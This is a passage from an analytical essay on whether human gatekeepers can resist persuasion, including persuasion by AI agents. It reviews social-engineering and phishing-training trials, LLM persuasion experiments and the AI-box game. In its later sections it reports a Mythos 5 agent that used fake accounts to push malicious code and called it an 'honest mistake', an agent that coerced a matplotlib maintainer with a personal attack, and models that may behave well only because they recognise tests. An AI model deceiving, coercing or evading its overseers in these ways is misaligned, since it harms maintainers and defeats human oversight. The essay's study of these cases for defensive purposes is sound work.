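Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tested a more technical request in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*. Four students telephoned 48 researchers in one university building, told them that their computers had a problem, and asked them to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. The program was harmless. Two weeks before the calls, some of the research groups had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests; others had received them one week before.

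| Warning | Ran the program | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None remembered | 12 of 26 | 46.15% |
| One week before the call | 1 of 11 | 9.09% |
| Two weeks before the call | 6 of 11 | 54.55% |

On these figures, the warning worked extremely well for a week and then not at all. But the only evidence that the effect faded is that six of the 11 people in the two-week group complied, compared with one person in the one-week group. The 95% intervals run from about 2% to 38% for the one-week group and from 28% to 79% for the two-week group. The article reports that the one-week group's compliance differed statistically significantly from that of both the two-week group and the unwarned group. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for each comparison.

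The researchers also counted people as warned only if they remembered receiving the material. They had intended the leaflet for two-thirds of the potential participants, yet fewer than half of those they reached were in the warned groups. So some of the 26 "unwarned" people had probably received the leaflet and forgotten it. People who remember a security leaflet may be more careful to begin with, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

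That flaw makes the two-week result more interesting, because those 11 people remembered the leaflet and six of them ran the program anyway. Bullée and colleagues suggest that the leaflet may have been too abstract for people to connect it with the call. If so, the engineer could remember a briefing about manipulative agents and still not connect it with an agent's claim that customers will lose service at five o'clock.

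The thesis reports a larger telephone sample of 92, in which 17.2% of the people who were warned complied, compared with 40% of those who weren't. (The university's news story says the telephone test had 162 people, but the thesis gives that number for the key test.) These results make it more likely that the warning helped. They give less support to the claim that the benefit vanishes between the first week and the second, so "one to two weeks" is only a rough guess at how long the effect of such a warning lasts.

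### What people expected of themselves

In a survey, 97% of respondents said they would never give their key to a stranger, and none said they would install software after a cold call. But in the experiments, about 59% of the unwarned employees gave up their key and 40% ran the program.

CREST describes the respondents as academic researchers in the Netherlands, so they may not have been the people the visitors and callers approached. But a difference between the groups could account for only a small part of the gap between 3% and 59%.

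Awkwardness probably explains part of the gap, as in the phone-search experiments by Sommers and Bohns, but people may also have failed to recognise the visitor as a threat. The survey asked about a stranger, while the real visitor arrived with a problem and a solution. People may have been right that they would refuse anyone they saw as a threat. Similarly, an engineer could sincerely promise never to approve a destructive script and still approve one that looks like routine maintenance.

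### Training in everyday work

Employers usually require a yearly course and send staff simulated phishing emails, rather than handing out a leaflet a week before an attack. Anyone who falls for a simulated email sees a training page, which the industry calls embedded training. Three large randomised trials have tested such training on employees during their normal work. Researchers at ETH Zurich ran two of them with company staff, and the third took place at a university health system in California.

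| Trial | Employees | Intervention | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich, 2019–20 | 14,733 | Training page after a failed test | 3,087 clicks | 3,593 clicks |
| ETH Zurich, 2019–20 | the same | Warning shown above the email | 3,964 clicks | 1,427 (short) or 1,289 (detailed) |
| ETH Zurich, 2021 | 4,554 | Training page after a failed test | 10 of 127 fell for all three emails | 1 of 151 |
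| ETH Zurich, 2021 | the same | Email the next morning threatening compulsory training | 10 of 127 | 2 of 136 |
| California, 2023 | 19,789 | Training page after a failed test | 1.6% to 31% clicked, depending on the email | 1.7 points lower on average |

In the earliest trial, training seems to have done harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a large company that sent each participant eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half of the participants saw a training page whenever they fell for one. That half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails, and the other half clicked on 5.2%. The page may have reassured people too much. In a questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire,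 so this explanation is plausible but not established. The engineer's company could make the same mistake if it planted a bad script as an exercise and then reassured her that no harm had been possible.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the Californian trial, in which each employee received one simulated phishing email in each of eight months. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page, while four other groups received different kinds of training. Training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5% (95% interval 5% to 14%). The benefit is probably real, but it is much smaller than the effect of the email's topic. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy.

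The compulsory yearly course did no better. Employees who had finished it within the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue for it. This part of the study was not randomised, but the course was assigned on a rolling yearly schedule, so the comparison is reasonable.

Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. If the failures had been spread among employees at random, roughly two-thirds would have clicked, so vulnerability was only mildly concentrated in certain people. Hundreds of employees avoided seven emails and fell for the eighth. A good record over a few months is therefore weak evidence that the engineer will refuse the next bad request, and an agent that can keep trying different requests has a considerable advantage over one that gets a single attempt.

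### Why a recent warning looks stronger

The leaflet at Twente cut the odds of handing over a key by about 65%, while embedded training in California cut the odds of clicking by less than 10%. This gap is too large to be explained by Twente's much higher baseline compliance, which left more room for improvement.

Much of the explanation is probably that the Californian employees hardly looked at their training. Only people who failed a test received any, a median of 10% in each round, whereas the Twente researchers gave out the leaflet before anyone had failed a test. More than half of the Californian training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The Californian trial is therefore a poor measure of how much the material helps someone who reads it, though a fair one of what an employer gains by offering it. Employees who completed an interactive session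 had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may simply have been more conscientious, but Ho and colleagues point out that people who finished the non-interactive version showed no such advantage, which is some evidence that the interactive material taught people something.

Recency matters too. The second Zurich trial, which sent its three emails within six weeks, found a benefit where the first had found harm. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, compared the training page with an email that taught employees nothing about phishing. The email told them the next morning that they had failed, copied in their manager and threatened compulsory training if they failed again. It worked about as well as the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder and not the content, and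 that people fall for phishing more through inattention than ignorance. Their conclusion about inattention is convincing, but the evidence that a reminder alone is enough is weaker, because an email copied to the manager is also a threat, and only 13 people in the three groups fell for all three emails.

If a reminder keeps people alert for a few weeks at most, a training page seen three months ago can't do much. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a trial that fits this, in which Jensen, Dinger and colleagues trained some of 355 university students and staff and sent the phishing email ten days later. People trained in mindfulness were less susceptible than people taught more rules, which again suggests that attention was the problem. The Californian result fits less well, since even employees who had taken the yearly course within the past month did no better. But a benefit that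 lasted only a week could have disappeared in a monthly average, and the course covered much more than phishing. Bullée and Junger (2020), in *Social engineering*, combined 19 studies with 23,146 participants and found that the effective interventions were fairly intensive and had a specific focus. The Twente leaflets focused on social engineering, which is what the tests then used.

The first Zurich trial minimized the delay between warning and decision by putting a warning directly above some of the simulated emails. Clicks fell by about two-thirds. A short warning that the email looked suspicious worked about as well as one that listed the reasons. The equivalent for the engineer is a notice on the script itself, which she would see as she decides. The trial is much better evidence for such a notice than the leaflet results are.

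The result overstates how well such warnings would work in practice, however, because the company showed them only on simulated phishing emails, so every warning was correct. A real filter would also flag some legitimate emails, and employees would learn to discount its warnings. Employees raised false alarms themselves, too. The trial gave them a button for reporting suspicious emails, and of their 7,191 reports about messages that weren't part of the exercise, 3,531 concerned harmless ones. These mistakes created little work, because software sorted most of the reports and the company's IT staff had to judge only 689. Similarly, an engineer who can send a doubtful script for a further check can be wrong about half the time without causing much trouble, but not if her only alternative to approving it is to block the release.

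Some of the more impressive results for routine training come from studies without a proper comparison. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes an experiment by Jansson and von Solms at a South African institution with 25,579 email users, in which 976 people who reacted unsafely in the first week did not do so in the second. The experimenters took this as learning, but most people who click on one email don't click on the next anyway. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed employees through 2024 with a different email each month and compared their later behaviour with a January baseline. It reports that within six months employees fell for the emails half as often. A run of less convincing emails could produce the same decline, since one email in California fooled seventeen times as many people as another.

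Many other studies didn't measure behaviour. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* summarises a meta-analysis that found a fairly large average effect (d = 0.75, or three-quarters of a standard deviation). Of the studies it covered, 48 measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions and 33 measured behaviour, and some of those 33 relied on people's own reports of what they did. Given the Twente survey's results, a stated intention to refuse should count as very weak evidence that someone would refuse.

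### A help desk that allegedly skipped its own rule

Clorox, which makes cleaning products, has sued Cognizant, which ran an IT help desk for it, in a California court. It blames Cognizant for a real attack in August 2023, a damaging intrusion. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes the complaint's claim that the attacker called and asked for credentials, and that Cognizant "handed the credentials right over."

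Clorox says that a rule should have prevented this. According to CPO Magazine, Clorox's filing describes a January 2023 meeting about a new procedure. The help desk was to direct locked-out employees to a tool for resetting their own passwords. If the tool wasn't available, staff were to ask for the caller's identification number in that system and the name of a manager. TechInformed reports the allegation that the help desk didn't verify the caller's identity and didn't notify the employee or the manager after the reset. Either step might have exposed him. The complaint also alleges that the help desk later reset the credentials of someone on Clorox's IT security team, again without verification, which gave the attacker wider access.

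Cognizant denies responsibility. In a statement quoted in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, it calls Clorox's security inept and says it reasonably performed the "narrow scope of help desk services" that Clorox had hired it for. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge threw out a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the $380 million suit continue. The ruling doesn't establish that the remaining claims are true.

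If Clorox's account is right, the caller didn't have to be persuasive. The rule required facts, so the help desk didn't need to judge whether he sounded honest. Hofling's nurses also had a clear rule, against taking medication orders by telephone, but doctors had weakened it by routinely breaking it. Something similar could happen at a help desk, where nearly every caller is a real employee who wants to get back to work, so a clerk who insists on the procedure mostly annoys innocent people.

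The alleged rule would also have been weak even if staff had followed it strictly. An attacker can research a manager's name and perhaps an identification number, and a notice sent after the reset arrives when he already has the password. Cognizant's staff could also apparently complete a reset without asking the questions. The engineer is in the same position if her company's release process requires her to confirm that a backup exists but the "approve" button works even when she hasn't.

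## Experiments in which AI systems persuade people

The callers and visitors at Twente worked from scripts, but an AI agent trying to get the engineer's approval can answer each of her objections in detail within seconds. Several large experiments have measured how well language models persuade people in such conversations. The participants were mostly members of the public recruited online, and none of them was responsible for protecting anything.

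### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (often cited as Schoenegger et al.), had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. About a fifth worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful.

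| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Honest advice from Claude raised quiz takers' scores more than honest advice from humans did, and its dishonest advice lowered their scores about twice as much as the humans' did. Quiz takers given Claude's wrong advice answered about 15 fewer questions correctly in every 100, losing roughly one in five of the answers they would have got right alone.

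Unlike most of the older compliance studies, this one included good advice as well as bad, so it can measure both how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Among the answers Claude argued for, H is the share of wrong answers that people rejected, and F is the share of right answers that they rejected.

d′ = z(0.551) − z(0.176) ≈ 0.13 + 0.93 = 1.06

c = −½ [0.13 − 0.93] = 0.40

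People working alone also score a d′ of 1.06, with c at zero. On these figures, Claude hardly changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and mainly made them more willing to agree. The calculation uses group averages, and the pattern was less clear in a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, where d′ fell from 1.37 to 1.17. Still, a general willingness to agree is a problem in someone who approves an agent's scripts, because although it does no harm when the scripts are sound, it makes them more likely to approve the rare one that isn't.

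Claude's influence also faded. It began about 13 percentage points above that of human persuaders and fell by about one point per question, but the decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Well-informed people would have this experience sooner, which could produce a drop by itself, but then compliance with human persuaders should also have dropped, and it didn't. People probably learned that Claude was unreliable. The engineer might never learn this about an agent that is honest for six months and deceives her once.

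Quiz takers weren't allowed to search the web, whereas the engineer can query the database herself.

### Manipulative tactics and their effect

An employer might try to protect the engineer by scanning the agent's messages for threats, guilt trips and false deadlines. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether such tactics predict how much people change. They ran nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to the same model, given only a goal and an instruction not to deceive. A third group read cards arguing for one side.

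The researchers measure propensity and efficacy separately, and a model can score high on one and low on the other. Propensity is how often the model's replies contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, social pressure to conform and false urgency. Efficacy is how much more often people who talked with the model changed their beliefs or acted than people who read the cards.

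In the policy experiments, another language model counted the manipulative cues and found them in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model that wasn't. Both versions moved people's opinions more than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but the version told to manipulate did no better than the other on any measure. In finance and health, telling the model to manipulate helped on some measures but not others.

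Individual cues also had mixed associations with persuasion. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model may well appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

So the engineer's employer shouldn't treat a message filter as a measure of how safe she is. A filter is worth having because it would catch some conduct that is objectionable in itself, but the messages it lets through could be just as persuasive as those it blocks.

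Participants were deciding about their own opinions, hypothetical investments and food supplements, and the most they believed they could lose was a bonus of a few dollars or pounds. There was often no correct choice, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake. The results also varied a lot by subject and country, which is a reason not to assume that any particular rate would hold at a software company.

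### Why the models persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models with 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Extra training in persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual and using a larger model had smaller effects. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company therefore can't infer how persuasive its agent is from the agent's size or from how little information the agent has about the engineer overseeing it.

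Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations in which people discussed a British policy or a charity with a human or AI persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the humans did. No individual human reliably beat the AI average.

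The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI kept a 4.1-point advantage. This advantage fell to zero when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

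This suggests that limiting how much the agent can write to the engineer, and how fast, would be an easy but partial protection. In the experiment, such limits removed about 30% of the AI's effect, but it was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The limits applied to length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. A short message may also leave out something the engineer needs to recognise a sound script.

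The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader made false claims. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied. If the engineer is no better at this, her impression that the agent is honest is very weak evidence that it is.

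Persuasion doesn't require false claims, though. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a 2026 experiment on disclosure, the chatbot persuaded people even though 95.7% of its claims passed an accuracy check. Telling participants that it was trying to persuade them reduced its effect. The engineer already knows that the agent is seeking her approval, so she may already have most of the protection that a warning would give her.

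More information may not always make AI more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. On tuition fees for illegal immigrants, they raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But instructions to argue with information lowered GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 points to 13 and made little difference to the other three models in the same experiment. Liu and colleagues suggested another possible reason for Claude's success, its heavy use of words like "absolutely" and "completely". But in the debater experiments, the AI won while using fewer such words than the humans.

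In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about elections but much less so about approvals, because an engineer's change of mind has to last only until she gives her approval.

### Getting people to act

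Most of these results concern opinions rather than actions such as an overseer's approval. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after talking with an AI for about seven minutes. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second.

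Surprisingly, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. The versions also differed little in how many signatures they got, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

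| Strategy | Rise in petition signing |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 points |
| Getting the person to plan when and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Escalating from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 points |

Escalating commitments, which is close to the old foot-in-the-door sales technique, appears to work when an AI uses it, but it wasn't much better than the alternatives. Eight quite different strategies all worked, so much of the effect may have come from something they shared, such as a patient partner who keeps returning to the request, though the experiment didn't isolate any shared factor.

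The agent could therefore get the engineer to approve the script without changing her opinion of it. She might still think it is badly written but approve it because she and the agent have already agreed on a time to run it. Her employer would miss this if it only asked her afterwards whether the agent's arguments had convinced her.

Signing a petition harms nobody, and a person who signs reluctantly loses only a minute and gets some emails. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade an engineer who knows that a wrong click could destroy customers' records.

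### Eight weeks with the same chatbot

Nearly all of these experiments consisted of short conversations with an unfamiliar AI, whereas an engineer may work with one agent for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied longer contact in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the newest large study. They built a chatbot on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2 and had 3,160 Americans use it for ordinary tasks. After a month, some participants' chatbots began to argue subtly against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

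Over eight weeks this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single open conversation on the same subject at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Part of the reason is that only 60% of the people with the persuasive version ever saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. If the other 40% were unaffected, the effect on those who did see it was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057. That is only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so the quiet remarks must also have been weak.

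Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid conversations overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people to discuss politics. The engineer lacks this protection because her job is to read the agent's requests, so the agent can always start the kind of direct conversation that worked. The study also doesn't show what happens when an agent resubmits the same rejected script every day for eight weeks, because the chatbot it tested made a few passing remarks and never asked for anything.

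### Acting out how a model is trained

If experience with an unreliable model makes people more careful, teaching them how models work might do the same. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLMimic, a roughly 15-minute exercise in which people act as a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate model answers to questions, and finally choose between two acceptable replies to earn a reward. Along the way they see how a model can pick up stereotypes and write persuasive messages. The comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

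Each of the 274 participants then met one of three AI persuaders. One asked for a donation to charity, one tried to get money for no good reason, and one recommended hotels while favouring certain options. Across all three, people who had done the exercise had 42% lower odds of going along with the AI (95% interval 4% to 65% lower, p = 0.045). In the comparison group, 32.4% of those who met the money-seeking AI agreed to pay. If the average effect applied to that AI, the exercise would lower this to about 22%.

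The result is barely statistically significant, and participants knew that no real money would leave their accounts. The persuasion came in the same session as the exercise, so the experiment tested the effect of a very recent warning. Twente's leaflets also looked effective at first, but their effect appears to have faded within two weeks.

A more serious problem for a gatekeeper is that the exercise lowered compliance with the charity and the hotel recommendations as well as with the attempt to extract money. In signal detection terms, it seems to have shifted people's criterion towards refusal without clearly helping them tell good requests from bad ones. One hint of better judgement was that, among those who agreed to pay, people who had done the exercise gave more to the charity and less to the money-seeker than the comparison group did. But these groups were small, and the exercise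 had affected who agreed to pay.

It is also unclear why the exercise worked. It raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores didn't predict who resisted. An employer who gave the engineer the exercise and then tested her knowledge of language models would learn little about whether she could refuse one.

### Arguments or social pressure

None of these experiments gave participants a professional duty, a rule to apply or colleagues to consult. They differed in what was at stake and in how long participants were in contact with the AI.

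| Experiment | What the participant decided | Real stakes | Contact with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Quiz answers | Pay for correct answers | Ten questions |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Opinions, investments, supplements | Part of a small bonus, as they believed | One conversation |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on experts | Opinions; a donation | None for opinions; up to £1 for the donation | One conversation per issue in each study |
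| Hackenburg and colleagues, on actions | Petitions and donations | Name, email address, small sums | About seven minutes |
| Chen and colleagues | Opinions | None | One conversation |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinions | None | Eight weeks, with few mentions |
| Fan and colleagues | Payments, a hotel | None | One conversation |

The models seem to change opinions mostly by supplying a large amount of plausible information. When the researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's replies, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. Adding manipulative cues usually did not make the AI more persuasive. In Milgram's experiments, by contrast, the experimenter gave hardly any reasons.

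But information can persuade people without giving them good reasons. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so an agent could badly mislead the engineer in calm, polite messages. Some people may also have taken the number of arguments as a sign that the case was strong, which is closer to trusting an expert than to weighing the evidence. Hofling's nurses similarly noticed the overdose but assumed that the doctor knew best.

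The experiments provide little evidence on whether an AI could also use the pressure that worked for Milgram, because they involved almost none of it. The AI had no rank, and disagreeing with it had no consequences. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, a 2025 experiment, came closest to testing group pressure. In it, a second AI agent listened to the persuader alongside the participant. People rated the persuader as more convincing when the second agent appeared to be persuaded than when it resisted. However, neither version differed significantly from the control condition, and the ratings don't show whether the second agent affected people's decisions.

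Measures that reduce awkwardness, such as an easy way to refuse, may therefore do little for an engineer whom the agent has convinced. She needs a way to check its claims without relying on it. Her own knowledge would help, but perhaps not much, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Whether the engineer already wants the clean-up may also matter. In the petition experiments, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but it got extra signatures mainly from people who did. An engineer who has wanted the database cleaned up for months is already convinced and needs only a push to act. This is another reason, separate from the evidence on obedience, to give the decision to someone with no stake in the clean-up.

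## People who already guard a decision against an AI

In almost all of the persuasion experiments, the participants had no decision to guard, unlike the engineer. Other people have been in a position like hers. Players of a game called the AI box have tried to refuse a human who pretends to be an AI asking for its freedom. In July 2026, the maintainer of a software project had to decide whether to approve malicious code while an AI agent pressed for its approval. Many people now approve the actions of AI agents as a routine part of their work.

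### The AI-box game

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, devised the game to settle a dispute over whether a dangerous AI would be harmless if it could only exchange text with someone who knew not to release it. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and they type messages to each other for two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper types "you are out", and otherwise the gatekeeper wins.

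Datawitch summarises the rules in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The AI player may lie and make threats within the story, but can't offer real bribes or threaten real harm. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the full two hours, but may ignore every argument, step out of character or refuse for no reason.

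A gatekeeper who types "no" for two hours therefore can't lose. No refusal counts as a mistake under the rules, whereas the engineer's company needs her to approve most of what its agent proposes.

Datawitch, a software engineer playing the gatekeeper, was certain of winning but lost to a housemate called Ra after about four hours of what felt like "a social marathon". By Datawitch's own summary of the rules, the gatekeeper had already won after two hours, but Datawitch chose to continue and later gave in. The engineer reviewing the agent's script could make the same mistake if she rejected it and then spent the afternoon answering the agent's messages about it.

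At least two people who commented on the post said they had won as gatekeepers, one of them "with ease" against a friend in about 2015. Another commenter offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that they would not release the AI. One of the winners suspected that gatekeepers seldom report their victories because nobody finds them surprising. If that is right, the published stories make the AI player look stronger than it is, and correcting for this would require a full count of games.

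Players also keep the transcripts secret. People in the discussion recall Yudkowsky reasoning that readers who saw one winning tactic would decide they could have resisted it. Datawitch adds that both players would have talked differently if they had expected to publish the conversation. These are decent reasons, but secrecy makes a reported loss very hard to interpret. One critic points out that a gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or agreed to report a loss so that people would worry more about AI. Another commenter suggests that a trusted third party could read the log and answer only those questions, which would make future games much better evidence.

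The players are also volunteers, often with a prior interest in whether an AI could talk its way out. Ra knew Datawitch well, and Datawitch knew that releasing Ra would hurt nobody. Datawitch replies that the game is harder for the AI player in other ways, since a real gatekeeper would face something more capable than a housemate every working day. Both points are fair, but they bias the result in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so we can't use the game to estimate how often a gatekeeper would give in to an AI. At most, it is an example of a confident person giving in to text alone despite having an absolute right to refuse. The nurses who predicted that they would reject an overdose order are better evidence of the same overconfidence.

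### A maintainer, a student and an agent

AISI was testing how well AI models could attack simulated computer networks when one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, turned to an unrelated, real project on GitHub, where programmers share code and review each other's changes. The agent proposed a change that contained malicious code and used fake identities to press for its approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when people objected, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and kept trying until it reached the limit on its run length.

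The maintainer never approved the change. No one in the older studies was in a position as close to the engineer's as the maintainer, because the agent had no rank and needed permission to add its code to the project.

Reuters (2026) traced the alarm to Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to improve his portfolio. He spotted the malicious code and posted a warning. Two accounts, both belonging to the agent, replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it. Both steps supported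 his warning. The maintainer eventually agreed with him and closed the request for security reasons.

AISI gives the maintainer more of the credit. It says a human maintainer "caught and refused to approve" the code, and mentions separately that a member of the public tested it. If the maintainer would have found the malicious code without that test, ordinary review worked. Otherwise, the project was safe because a stranger happened to be looking for work that week. Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer to ask.

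It probably helped that the argument was about what a piece of code did, which Demir could check by running it, whatever the two accounts wrote. Participants in the persuasion experiments mostly had no comparable test. The engineer could run the agent's script on a copy of the database, which would settle more than rereading the agent's explanation.

Demir also objected in public, before the maintainer had approved anything, and gave a specific reason. Milgram's first refusing peer did much the same when he quit just after the learner had demanded to be let out. The agent's second account was like the peers who urged Milgram's participants to continue, who had little effect. Both comparisons fit Milgram's results, but one case can't confirm either.

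The maintainer could also safely wait, because the code stayed out of the project until somebody approved it, so the agent gained nothing if nobody replied. The same is true of the engineer's script, except that her manager may be waiting for the clean-up.

Demir didn't know he was dealing with an AI, so that knowledge could not have helped him. He took the agent for a human "because it was clearly lying to me". A warning about manipulative AI might have meant nothing to him at that moment, but he managed without one because he was suspicious of the code, whoever had written it.

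All of this evidence comes from one refusal. An agent that succeeded with half of all maintainers would still fail with the other half, so this case is very weak evidence of how often people would refuse. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The agent's behaviour is also a poor base rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%). But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it look as if the agent could complete the task only by breaking the rules. An agent maintaining a company's database would normally work under very different conditions.

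### Why the agent's own account is a poor guide

In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model acted as it did and whether other models might do the same. The findings that matter most to a gatekeeper are in the technical report behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, for which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

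The invalid justifications may be the harder problem for the engineer. Suppose the agent writes in its log that the records it wants to delete are only test data. If she reads the log carefully and finds it sensible, she has checked the agent's reasoning but not the records. It could help to ask the agent whether the script would hurt any customers, since the model often answered questions like that correctly. But her employer can't conclude from good answers that the agent will act on them.

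XenoSpectrum reports that newer models did much less of this in both organisations' tests. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognised they were being tested. If so, an agent's good record in testing would be weak evidence of how it would behave at the engineer's company, and the company would still need a gatekeeper.

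A refusal doesn't always end the matter, either. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision. Milgram's experimenter pressured participants only during the session, whereas this agent targeted the maintainer outside the review and after he had refused. The case also complicates the idea of recording the engineer's name beside every decision, because her manager may need to know who refused the script but the agent does not.

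### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

The maintainer and the student faced an agent seeking something from them, but people far more often oversee an agent that works for them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people oversee an agent when it visits web pages with dark patterns, deceptive designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The researchers built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern, and gave 22 people ordinary tasks such as buying a product or posting a comment.

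Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised eight other tasks by watching a recording of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator. They could pause the recording. Letting it run counted as approving the agent's actions, and skipping it counted as disagreeing. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

The table gives the share of people who avoided the manipulation for nine of the 16 designs.

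| Manipulative design | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| False time limit | 100% | 100% |
| Wording that shames people for declining | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated interruptions | 83.3% | 100% |
| Misleading claims about what others chose | 100% | 90.9% |
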